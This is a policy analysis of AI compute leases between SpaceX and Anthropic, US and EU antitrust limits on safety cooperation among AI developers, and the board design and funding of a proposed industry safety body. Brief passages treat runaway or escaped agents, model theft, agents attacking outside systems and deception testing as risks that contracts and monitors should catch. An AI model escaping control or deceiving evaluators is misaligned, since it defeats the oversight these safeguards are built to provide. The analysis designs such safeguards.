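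SpaceX's exposure is growing, however. If its other revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, Anthropic's full fee would make up about half of SpaceX's total revenue. Musk also expects to add around 10 gigawatts of compute in 2027. If SpaceX builds that for Anthropic without a firm order, it will be in the same position as the printing press owner. It would already have paid for the chips and buildings, so it would accept a much lower fee rather than leave them idle. New customers would also be harder to find if other suppliers finished their own data centres at the same time.

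### Minimum term and notice

The initial term should last at least until the tenant expects to have enough capacity elsewhere. After that, the notice period should match the time the tenant needs to replace the capacity. Google, Amazon and Microsoft offer Anthropic more security than SpaceX does because, Infobae reported, their contracts mostly can't be cancelled unless one side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. However, Anthropic must pay even for capacity it doesn't use.

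The two parties' notice periods can differ. SpaceX might need three months to find a new tenant for chips that Anthropic would need nine months to replace. A contract could let the tenant leave on three months' notice and require nine from the owner. The owner would want a higher fee in return, since it gives up the chance to use the chips itself or rent them to someone who pays more.

If nine months' notice is unacceptable, the owner can take the chips back gradually. Suppose SpaceX gives three months' notice, then takes them back at a steady rate over the next six months. If Anthropic's replacements arrive evenly over the full nine months, it never has fewer GPUs than it started with. If they all arrive at the end, it loses 975,000 GPU-months, half what it would lose if SpaceX took all the chips back at once after three months. This should be easier to negotiate than a longer notice period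 because SpaceX still starts recovering capacity after three months.

A termination fee would also protect the tenant. SpaceX accepted one in April 2026 in its agreements with Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. SpaceX would supply compute and could buy Cursor at a valuation of $60 billion. If it gave up that option, it would owe a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion in deferred fees for services. But Anthropic would receive nothing if SpaceX left after the initial term. A fee of $2.7 billion to $8 billion would cover the loss estimated above. An owner that had found a much better-paying customer might still leave, but the tenant would have money to buy compute at short-term prices.

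### Priority in a shortage

SpaceX told investors that the agreements let it reallocate capacity to its own projects if necessary, but claimed it had enough for both those projects and the agreements. Musk warned that SpaceX could take compute back if capacity became "super tight", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal* (2026). Neither statement specifies which company would lose capacity if part of a site failed.

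When a site loses capacity, the fairest simple rule is to cut every user, including the owner, by the same percentage. Suppose a site has 600,000 GPUs, of which a tenant rents 325,000, and a power failure disables 120,000. Under an equal cut, the tenant loses 20 per cent of its GPUs. If the owner serves itself first, all 120,000 come from the tenant's share, and the tenant loses 37 per cent. The contract could allow exceptions for work that protects people, such as containing a runaway agent, as long as they apply equally to the owner's and the tenant's projects.

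The contract should also distinguish accidents from problems the owner caused. Willison noted that the gas turbines at Colossus initially ran without air-pollution permits or pollution controls. If a regulator shut down unpermitted equipment, the owner should not escape liability by calling the shutdown an event beyond its control. Google's lease from SpaceX is a partial model for handling late delivery, since it let Google leave or pay for fewer chips. But a lower fee does not replace the missing compute, so a tenant might prefer a claim on compute at the owner's other sites.

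### Confidentiality of workloads

According to SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic keeps ownership of its content, models and related data. But SpaceX could still infer from power use when Anthropic starts a large training run. A contract can limit this information to the staff who operate the site, forbid them to pass it to the Grok team, and require an outside auditor to check who looked at it. The tenant should also be able to remove and destroy its data before it returns the machines.

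The agreement with Cursor shows why an owner might want access to a tenant's data. SpaceX expected Cursor to give it users' coding prompts and records of how they revised their software, and it told investors that these would improve Grok. Cursor had agreed to work on models with SpaceX, so sharing this data was part of the deal. A rival tenant's contract needs to clearly ban the same use of its data, including summaries and usage statistics.

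The contract's confidentiality terms must not prevent safety reports. Staff who see signs of stolen models or escaped agents should be able to alert a named, independent assessor without first asking either company's commercial managers. Otherwise, the tenant could use confidentiality to hide an accident, or the owner could use its suspicions as an excuse to inspect a competitor's work.

### Change of control

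SpaceX later bought Cursor, which also relied on models from OpenAI. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (28 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access and proposed to do so on 12 November. That was 76 days after the announcement, less than the 90 days in the SpaceX leases. Cursor's product had not changed, but OpenAI would now be supplying a competitor's subsidiary.

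The case concerns access to models rather than chips, and an application like Cursor can switch to another developer's model more easily than Anthropic can move hundreds of thousands of GPUs. A compute tenant therefore needs more protection after a takeover than an application does. Both parties are at risk, because a rival of the owner could buy the tenant, or a rival of the tenant could buy the data centre.

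A change-of-control clause should define the event to include the sale of a majority of votes as well as the sale of the company, because who controls the owner may matter more to the tenant than the owner's legal name. This is especially important for Anthropic because Musk controls SpaceX's votes. After a change of control, the other party could have the right to leave, but only after the full notice period, with the price fixed until then. If the new owner is a direct competitor, stricter limits on who may see workload data should take effect on the day of the sale.

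The safety terms also have to survive a sale. A buyer should have to accept them in writing before it takes control, and if the buyer refuses, the tenant should be able to leave without penalty. Otherwise, a tenant could spend months negotiating safety duties with one owner and then end up leasing from another that had promised nothing.

### Who decides that a safety breach occurred

SpaceX is badly placed to judge Anthropic. It might gain almost $1.5 billion a month by leasing the chips to someone else, and its own models might benefit from a competitor's trouble. But because it depends on Anthropic's fees, it might also ignore a real danger. An independent panel avoids both problems. Each company could choose one technical expert, and those two could choose a chair whom neither company employs or pays for anything else. Once a joint safety body exists, it could supply the panel, though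 if the body ran on SpaceX's chips, it would have a conflict of interest too.

"Actions that harm humanity" is too vague for a panel to apply. A contract could list events that the panel can verify, such as:

- the theft of a model from the leased site;
- an agent on the site attacking systems outside it;
- training beyond a limit that the tenant had accepted;
- refusal to admit evaluators whom the tenant had agreed to admit.

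The list will miss some dangers, so it should also cover any other serious and immediate threat to life, with a higher standard of proof for these unlisted threats.

A dangerous process may do harm before the panel can act, so the owner should be able to isolate a specific workload immediately while the rest of the lease continues. Suppose, for illustration, that real breaches occur in 2 per cent of months, and that monitoring detects 90 per cent of them but raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other months. There would be real alarms in 1.8 per cent of all months and false alarms in 4.9 per cent, so only about 27 per cent of alarms would be genuine. When false alarms are this common, a single alarm should not end a lease. A temporary restriction does limited damage if the alarm is false and may still contain a real problem.

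The owner must not profit from the restriction. For the few days before the panel meets, it could suspend the fee for the isolated chips and leave them idle except for work needed to investigate the incident. If the panel found no breach, the owner would compensate the tenant. If it found one, the remedy should fit the breach, from a repair deadline for minor failures to eviction for the most serious. The termination fee would not apply to a justified eviction. One owner's lease cannot commit other suppliers, so whether several should withdraw compute together is a separate question.

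### Appeal

Either party should be able to appeal to a second group of experts, since the first panel could misread technical evidence. The appeal should have a short deadline, perhaps two weeks for a restriction and longer for an eviction. During the appeal, any workload the panel considers dangerous should stay isolated while the tenant's other work continues. Publishing the decision with trade secrets removed would help later panels apply similar standards and let outsiders notice if an owner kept making unfounded accusations.

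The 90-day exit can defeat all these protections, because an owner that accuses its tenant and loses, both before the panel and on appeal, could still give notice the next day. The contract should therefore bar the owner from ending the lease for a fixed period after a failed accusation, unless the tenant stops paying or commits a new breach. On the assumptions used here, that period and the notice period should total at least nine months.

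## Checking what competition law allows

Rival developers in the United States can probably test models together and warn each other about dangers, but an agreement to slow training could be illegal even if its only aim is safety. The government had apparently granted no exemption for such agreements by early December 2026. A joint safety body can start with tests, incident reports and voluntary standards, but limits on training probably require legislation. That complicates the order of steps, because developers should ideally settle those limits before they share compute.

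### Why a safety agreement can be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, are almost always harmful, so courts condemn them without examining their effects. Lawyers call these agreements illegal *per se*. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm.

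An agreement to train smaller models or release them later could count as restricting output, since customers would get less than they would under competition. Good motives are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court held that they could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of competition experts, thought the case might bar courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all. On that reading, showing that an agreement reduced cyberattacks on the public might not help defend it in court, but showing that it led to a model customers trust more might, because that is a better product.

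The wording of an agreement also matters. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow capability development collectively with a much more defensible promise to fund safety research together while each developer sets its own timetable.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the Act, but only the department can bring criminal cases. State attorneys general, customers and competitors can sue too, and private plaintiffs who win normally recover three times their losses. Reassurance from the federal agencies therefore removes only part of the risk.

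### Activities from safest to riskiest

No court appears to have ruled on AI safety cooperation, so the placings below are judgments from the general rules.

| Activity | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tests | Low | Each developer learns about dangers but still decides alone what to release |
| Incident reports | Low if technical | Warnings improve security without revealing prices, customers or release dates |
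| Pooled compute | Moderate | It can add capacity, but members may learn each other's plans or bargain as one buyer |
| Common release standards | Moderate if voluntary, high if binding | They inform customers, but can delay products and exclude rivals |
| Agreed limits on training | High | Members promise to develop less, or more slowly, than they otherwise would |
| Joint refusal to supply a non-member | Highest | Competitors use a scarce input to keep a rival out |

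In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Tests on unreleased models would be more useful but riskier, because they could show a developer what a rival's model can do and when it is likely to be released. An independent tester could reduce this risk by telling other developers only about dangers they need to act on.

A lease such as SpaceX's helps Anthropic serve more customers, which counts in the lease's favour. A mutual reserve could do the same if a neutral operator keeps each member's forecasts from the others. But if the reserve also capped how much compute each member could use for training, it would carry the same high legal risk as any other limit on training.

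Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, compared four ways to pause development, taken from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023). In the first, a developer pauses by itself under public pressure, which involves no agreement and little legal risk. In the second, several developers sign a contract to pause whenever one member's model fails a test, and a court might condemn the contract outright. In the third, each developer signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when any model fails. Felstead thought a court might apply the rule of reason if an independent auditor used objective tests. Signing separately gives little protection, however, if each developer signs because it knows the others will. The fourth, a pause required by law, would not violate competition law.

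The closest precedent for refusing compute is *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). A gas industry association had refused to approve a company's burner, and gas suppliers then refused to provide gas for it. The Supreme Court held that the alleged conduct was illegal *per se*. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Court limited *per se* illegality mainly to groups that have market power or control something a competitor needs. While chips are scarce, a group that includes the largest cloud companies could well meet that condition. The same risk arises if suppliers jointly withdraw compute from a member as a penalty. A supplier that decides alone faces much less legal risk, since companies may generally choose their own customers.

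### What the National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 to encourage joint research, then extended it to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. It requires courts to judge the activities it covers under the rule of reason. If partners notify both the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, it also limits damages to actual losses, so a rival that proves a loss of $100 million recovers $100 million rather than $300 million. Defendants who win may recover their legal fees. The law gives partners no immunity, so they can still lose in court.

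The Act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. Felstead expects it to protect developers that design tests together or share measures of how well models resist attack. The rule-of-reason protection applies to making or performing a contract, so developers should put even friendly cooperation in writing.

The Act doesn't cover exchanges of prices, costs and sales data that the joint work doesn't need. It also excludes agreements to divide markets and most agreements on how members market or provide their own products. Felstead reads this last exclusion as applying to development pauses. The Act also excludes most restrictions on members' other research, which would include a limit on training. Pooled compute may fall outside the Act too if members only combine existing data centres to run existing products, because joint production in existing facilities qualifies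 only if it involves a new product or technology.

Standards bodies have their own protection if they develop voluntary standards by consensus, through open procedures that balance different interests and allow appeals. A body that three founders control, or that forces its members to comply, might not qualify. This protection limits damages for the body and its full-time staff, but not for the competing companies that take part and stand to benefit. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore owe triple damages over a standard even if their planned Standards Authority owed only single damages.

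### Felstead's proposed reforms

Felstead suggested two changes to legislation and two steps the agencies could take without Congress. He repeated them for a wider audience in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), published by Lawfare.

His most ambitious proposal would amend the 1984 Act to allow pauses in response to specific dangers, such as a newly discovered ability. The process would have to be transparent, open to review and limited in time. Congress would also have to change the exclusion for restrictions on other research. Even then, courts would still judge a pause under the rule of reason instead of condemning it outright, and the engineers' case would remain a problem there. A law meant to protect pauses should therefore say that courts may count safety benefits to the public.

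Felstead's second proposal is an exemption for sharing information about risks from frontier models. It follows a 2015 law that let companies exchange information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted such an exemption, which would also cover assistance in preventing, investigating or reducing a risk. Companies could abuse a term as broad as "assistance", although the institute also proposed letting the agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, mentioned a July bill from Senators Banks and Schiff with a similar exemption for sharing threat information. That exemption would help with incident reports but would not authorise a slowdown.

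The agencies could also publish new guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Their 2000 guidelines, withdrawn in December 2024, said the agencies would generally not challenge a research collaboration if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. That rule would be little help to a body that wants every frontier developer to join, so Felstead suggested a safe harbour specifically for safety research.

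Developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a proposed arrangement. The department may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. A favourable answer describes only the department's present intention. Felstead suspects developers have not asked partly because an inconclusive answer would add to their uncertainty.

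### The waiver dispute of September 2026

Amodei wrote in September that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to work together on safety, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. He cited airlines as an industry where competitors help one another with safety.

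Lehane was defending talks about safety, whereas Amodei also wanted limits on how developers train models. Lehane is probably right about tests and technical warnings, and Amodei has good reason to want government support for the limits. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had by October asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to permit a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond a waiver for talks.

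The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption. This was his personal opinion, but it was also the administration's first public reaction. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, he thought existing law could accommodate safety cooperation and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. On 17 September he said none had asked. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that the government was considering updating its 2014 statement on sharing information about cyber threats to cover AI.

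Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance or quick review letters. Two officials from the previous administration, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, saw no need for one either.

In July both agencies were still revising their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and they appear to have issued no replacement by early December. The Department of Justice (2026) published AI guidance on 3 December, but it explains how prosecutors will evaluate companies' compliance programmes. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the guidance creates no new legal obligations and mentioned no protection for agreements between competitors. The FTC is investigating AI companies over possibly unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments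 In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The Justice Department has spoken favourably about safety cooperation, but developers apparently have no written assurance about any particular arrangement.

The White House's encouragement of common standards doesn't fill this gap. On 3 December administration officials met signatories of a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company can carry out those controls by itself. A warning for joint restrictions is *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), in which oil companies argued that officials had known about and approved their scheme to raise prices, and the Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity.

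### Pooled compute in the European Union

A US waiver would not protect an arrangement that affects European markets. EU law covers informal coordination and exchanges of information as well as formal agreements, as Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes. It exempts some joint research automatically, but competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is at most 25 per cent, which the leading developers might exceed.

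Joint buying can also raise competition concerns. In 2020 the European Commission fined buyers of ethylene, a chemical used in plastics, €260 million for coordinating how they negotiated with suppliers, according to Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry*. Developers that secretly agreed on what to offer for chips could face similar action. A joint facility that openly buys chips for its own use is easier to justify, but its members should keep negotiating separately for the rest of their compute.

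### How a safety body could shut out rivals

Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable. aicentral points out in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company that helps write a release standard can influence when a competitor's model passes it. Fixed costs also favour large companies, even if nobody intends this. If certification cost $10 million, it would equal about 0.06 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, but 20 per cent of the revenue of a developer that earned $50 million in the same period.

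Anyone can download and run an open model, so if a standard required developers to monitor every user or withdraw a faulty model, no open model could pass, however well it performed in tests. A standard that specifies the result, such as resistance to a particular attack, gives developers more choice of methods. Some open models may still deserve stricter treatment, since users can remove their safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. The body should publish its evidence for any stricter rule so that outsiders can check whether the danger justifies excluding a competitor.

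Access to safety work can also be a commercial advantage. Anthropic gives members of Project Glasswing, its programme to find security flaws in critical infrastructure, exclusive access to its Mythos Preview model. Critics have argued that this could violate the Sherman Act. A joint safety body should therefore give non-members its warnings and test methods on fair terms, unless publishing them would help attackers.

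### Safeguards to write in from the start

The founding documents should list what the body may do and state that each developer sets its own prices, training plans and release dates. The body should admit any developer that meets published technical criteria, and give those it rejects its reasons and a chance to appeal. Fees should rise with a developer's revenue so that small developers can afford to join.

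Open membership is not enough, because members can pack a vote. In the dispute behind *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic conduit. The Supreme Court refused to grant antitrust immunity to the steel company that led the effort.

Independent staff should collect confidential data and give members only what they need to remove a danger. A report about an escaped agent should describe the flaw and the repair but leave out the customer's name, the training budget and the next release date. A lawyer should attend meetings between competitors and stop any discussion of customers, training budgets or release dates.

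The safety body's own staff should also interpret its standards. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), volunteers from a competing company helped write an official letter suggesting that Hydrolevel's boiler safety device was dangerous. The competitor's salespeople used the letter against Hydrolevel, and the Supreme Court held the engineering society liable. An AI safety body that lets Google's employees judge Anthropic's models, or the reverse, would run the same risk.

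Before starting work, the body should request a business review letter and, if it qualifies, notify both agencies under the 1984 Act. It should ask about tests and incident reports separately from limits on training, so that doubts about the limits do not delay an answer on the rest.

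## Setting up the safety body: members, votes, tasks and money

Developers should not hold enough seats on a joint safety body's board to block a rule by themselves. If the board has nine seats and a rule needs six votes, developers can hold at most three seats. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic apparently haven't said how the board of their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would vote, and don't appear to have launched the body yet. They modelled it on FINRA but left out the government supervision that gives FINRA much of its power.

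### Where the plan stood in December 2026

In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. An online news aggregator claimed in October that they had formally launched it, but other reports don't support this. On 8 October, Daws (2026) wrote in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, "may permit" industry leaders to establish a self-regulatory organisation. The three companies discussed auditors and internal controls with the White House on 3 December, and CNA's report of the meeting doesn't mention a standards authority. This doesn't prove that the body hadn't launched, but a launch would probably have drawn more attention.

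The Standards Authority would write rules for incident reports, accredit auditors and support outside testing before release. The working group hasn't decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. According to 李, some members of the group doubt that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that already does some of this testing, has the resources for increasingly complex tests. They want to add to CAISI's tests, but the group hasn't agreed on how to divide the work.

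CAISI could keep the tests that require classified knowledge, such as those for weapons, while the new body accredits private testers for the rest. The body would still need a few testers of its own to repeat some of the private tests, since it can hardly judge work it can't do itself. If CAISI and a private tester disagree about a model, the more worrying result should stand until someone explains the difference. Otherwise, a developer could rely on whichever tester was more lenient.

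### From Hassabis's proposal to a private body

Demis Hassabis proposed the body in July, while running Google DeepMind. He gave up that job in August but remains the company's chair and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis called for a "federally overseen" organisation similar to FINRA. It would test models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. Because tests go out of date, the body would refresh them every quarter, SiliconANGLE reported. Developers would submit models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them "to be deployed in the US market", as quoted by SiliconANGLE. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate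 an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grew, according to Axios.

The federal version would have come under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Fortune (2026). The SEC has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. Congress gave FERC similar authority over NERC, the electricity grid's standards body, so Fortune overstates when it calls the SEC the only federal agency with such authority. Congress could likewise put the Commerce Department in charge of an AI body. The White House tried to act by executive order instead, but the draft did not win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan.

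Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the differing proposals of the three companies' leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries and give those that complied access to frontier models and markets as a reward. An unsupervised private American body gives none of the three leaders what he asked for. The companies may have settled on it because it was the only version they could start without a government.

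### The Frontier Model Forum and FINRA

The three companies already have a private body, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum's *Our mission* describes it as a non-profit whose board is made up of members' representatives. In 2023 the Forum set up a fund for safety research and began work on a process for developers to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities, according to its *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The Forum has no evident power to punish a member that ignores a warning.

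The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is also an industry-funded non-profit and has the same tax status as the Forum. Its powers come from securities law.

| | Frontier Model Forum | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | A few large AI companies | More than 3,000 brokerage firms | Undecided |
| Board | Members' representatives | More public than industry governors | Not announced |
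| Duty to join | None | Almost every broker that deals with the public | None reported |
| Penalties | None evident | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not announced |
| Government supervisor | None | SEC | None planned |

The SEC supervises FINRA. It must approve most new FINRA rules, usually after inviting public comments, and it can change existing rules itself. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can restrict its powers or remove its officers.

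Without a supervisor and the law behind it, the Standards Authority couldn't stop a developer from leaving when a rule became expensive. NERC was in this position for decades, and companies violated its standards. If the developers on the board agreed on a weak rule, nobody could order them to strengthen it. A developer penalized unfairly would have to sue. The Authority would also lose some of the protection from competition law that courts have given to rules the SEC supervises.

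Members can capture a self-regulator, as happened at FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. The association was responsible for policing the dealers on Nasdaq, a stock market it owned. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks and found that, for 70 of them, dealers almost never quoted prices ending in an odd number of eighths of a dollar, such as $10 1/8. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. An SEC report in 1996 found that dealers had too much influence over the association and that it had failed to police them. The association had to give the public at least half the seats on its board and separate its regulators from the market.

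Supervision was not enough to prevent the problem, and outside researchers noticed it before the SEC acted. But the SEC could force the association to change. A private AI body should expect similar pressure from its members, with only bad publicity to counter it. Because it has far fewer members than FINRA, each will have more influence.

If the developers can't get a supervisor now, they can commit in the founding documents to accepting one later. They could promise to submit their rules to a federal agency as soon as Congress names one, and publish drafts for comment in the meantime. Supervision would become essential if developers had to pass the body's tests to sell in the United States, as Hassabis proposed. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. An AI body with similar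 legal power over market access would probably need similar review.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. This threshold rises as models improve, and the Forum deliberately made the definition broad to admit more developers. The definition is less suitable for deciding who must follow safety rules. If today's best model can help someone build a weapon, an equally capable model that another developer releases two years from now will be just as dangerous, but it may not count as frontier.

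Anthropic has proposed a test based mainly on size. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the company's framework covers developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. An accountant can check most of this, and small companies know that they are exempt. But the framework would not cover a company that trained a dangerous model cheaply.

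Under the September plan, the Standards Authority would write benchmarks to decide which models need evaluation. Dangerous ability is the most relevant criterion, but detecting it requires testing the model, and the members would be choosing a threshold that also applies to their rivals.

These definitions work better together. The size test could determine which developers must submit models for a short screening, and the screening results could determine which models need full evaluation. Evaluators could also call in a smaller developer's model if there were published evidence that it had a dangerous ability. Independent board members should set the thresholds, because each developer will prefer thresholds that cover its competitors.

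### Votes on a nine-seat board

Suppose a board has five developers and four independent members, and a rule needs six votes to pass. Any four members can block a rule, so four developers can block one that every independent member supports. More generally, on a board of n seats where a rule needs q votes, any n − q + 1 members can block it.

Suppose B rents most of its compute from A and always votes as A does. A can then count on two of the five developer votes and needs only two more to block a rule, so three separate interests can defeat the independents. If C also depends on A and votes with it, two interests are enough.

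B's dependence on A has the largest effect on rules that most developers would accept. Suppose all the independents support a rule and each developer has a 30 per cent chance of opposing it. If the developers decide separately, at least four oppose the rule, and it fails, about 3 per cent of the time. If B copies A, it fails about 6 per cent of the time. When each developer has a 70 per cent chance of opposing the rule, it fails 53 per cent of the time if they decide separately and 55 per cent if B copies A.

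A also gains power to pass rules, because the four independents need two developers' votes and A can deliver both. The independents may therefore soften a rule to please A, or support one that mainly burdens A's competitors.

Among the founders, Google and Anthropic are the closest real example of a supplier and its tenant, since Google supplies Anthropic and owns shares in it. But Google makes up only about 14 per cent of the compute commitments Anthropic disclosed in November, and Anthropic was willing to sign the Paris call without Google. A tenant with one main supplier would find it harder to disagree with that supplier.

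The obvious remedy is recusal, where a member with a conflict of interest doesn't vote. If B sits out, recusal restores the original position only if the number of votes needed falls from six to five. If a rule still needs six votes, any three of the eight remaining members can block it. C, D and E can then stop a rule without A, which they couldn't do before. A two-thirds requirement has the same result, because two-thirds of eight rounds up to six.

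| Board | Votes needed | Separate developers needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers, four independents | 6 of 9 | 4 |
| The same, with B copying A | 6 of 9 | 3 |
| The same, with B and C copying A | 6 of 9 | 2 |
| B sits out | 6 of 8 | 3 |
| B sits out | 5 of 8 | 4 |
| Four developers, five independents, B copies A | 6 of 9 | 3 |
| Four developers, five independents, B copies A | 5 of 9 | They need an independent |
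| Three developers, six independents, B copies A | 6 of 9 | They need an independent |

Recusal works best for individual cases, such as whether A's model has passed a test. A and B should both sit out that vote. Recusal is less useful for general rules, such as a limit on dangerous tests, because they affect every developer. If all the developers sat out, the independent members would decide alone.

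An independent majority doesn't by itself end the developers' veto. If a board has five independents and four developers, and a rule needs six votes, the developers can block it by voting together. To remove the veto, a board of n members that needs q votes to pass a rule must have no more than n − q developers, or three in this example. The developers can then still block a rule by persuading one of the six independents to oppose it, or two if the rule needs only five votes.

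### Who appoints the board

Developers shouldn't choose the independent board members, since just one who sides with them can restore their veto. FINRA's members elect some of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium and large firms so that the largest can't win every elected seat. An AI body could let the largest developers elect one board member, smaller developers another, and developers of open models a third. Hassabis suggested including open-source representatives, but it's unclear whether the founders have kept that idea.

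A nominating committee of universities, consumer groups and technical societies could choose the six independents. Each should serve one term of perhaps six years, so that nobody needs the developers' approval for reappointment. Independents should hold no shares in a developer, receive a fixed salary from the body, and wait a couple of years after leaving before they take a job with a developer. Strict rules will exclude some good candidates, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

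Some of the reported candidates could have conflicts of interest. According to 李, the working group has discussed Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Joe Biden, for senior posts. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano have rare expertise, but METR might need accreditation from the new body, and Christiano has a duty to an organisation tied to one of the body's members. They could give technical advice openly without deciding cases in which their own organisations have an interest.

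### What needs a supermajority

High voting requirements protect members from unexpected decisions but can also block rules they need. The board could therefore require more votes to give the body new powers than to use the powers it already has. The following scheme assumes three developers and six independents.

| Decision | Requirement | Can the three developers stop it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Routine changes to tests | Staff decide and publish their reasons | No |
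| Admitting a developer that meets the criteria | 5 votes | No |
| A new safety rule | 6 votes | No |
| A temporary emergency measure | Takes effect unless 6 vote to cancel it | No |
| A new power for the body | 7 votes | Yes |

The last row gives developers a reason to join, since the body can't acquire new powers if they all object. If B copies A because it depends on A, two separate developers can block a new power. The founding documents should therefore include any emergency power, as far as competition law allows.

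The emergency measure reverses the normal vote, so opponents have to find a majority to stop it. The European Union introduced a similar rule in 2011 for fining euro countries with excessive deficits, under which a fine proposed by the European Commission would stand unless a large majority of governments rejected it. Such a rule helps only if officials are willing to propose something unpopular, and in 2016 the Commission recommended fines of zero for Spain and Portugal.

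### Who may publish findings

Publication should work in the same way. If a nine-member board needs six votes to release a test result and five members are developers, four of them can keep it secret. If the scientific staff can publish unless six members vote to delay, the five developers need one independent member to vote with them. If only three of the nine members are developers, they need three independent members.

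Some delay in publishing is reasonable, because a report on how to get past a model's safeguards could help attackers if it appears before the developer has had time to repair the fault. A 90-day limit would be similar to common practice for software flaws, though the staff should be able to publish a general warning sooner. For immediate dangers, Anthropic's draft bill would require outside evaluators to notify the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The safety body could adopt the same deadline for warning a government before any law requires it.

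Developers should have the right to correct factual mistakes and remove trade secrets before publication, but not to approve the conclusions. The staff should also publish how many tests they ran and how many results they held back. Otherwise, outsiders would see only the favourable results and couldn't tell how many unfavourable ones there were.

### Who pays

Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry because large-scale testing needs expensive experts and a lot of compute. At the price Google pays SpaceX, 1,000 GPUs cost about $100 million a year. That is a large budget for a charity or a small government unit, but it is less than 1 per cent of what Anthropic was spending on compute in the first half of 2026.

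A fee of 0.1 per cent of AI revenue would be simple to calculate. Anthropic would owe $81 million a year at its October rate of sales, while a developer with $50 million in AI revenue would owe $50,000. Votes shouldn't depend on how much each member pays, since the largest developers would then control the body that judges them. The budget needs protection against a member that threatens to stop paying.

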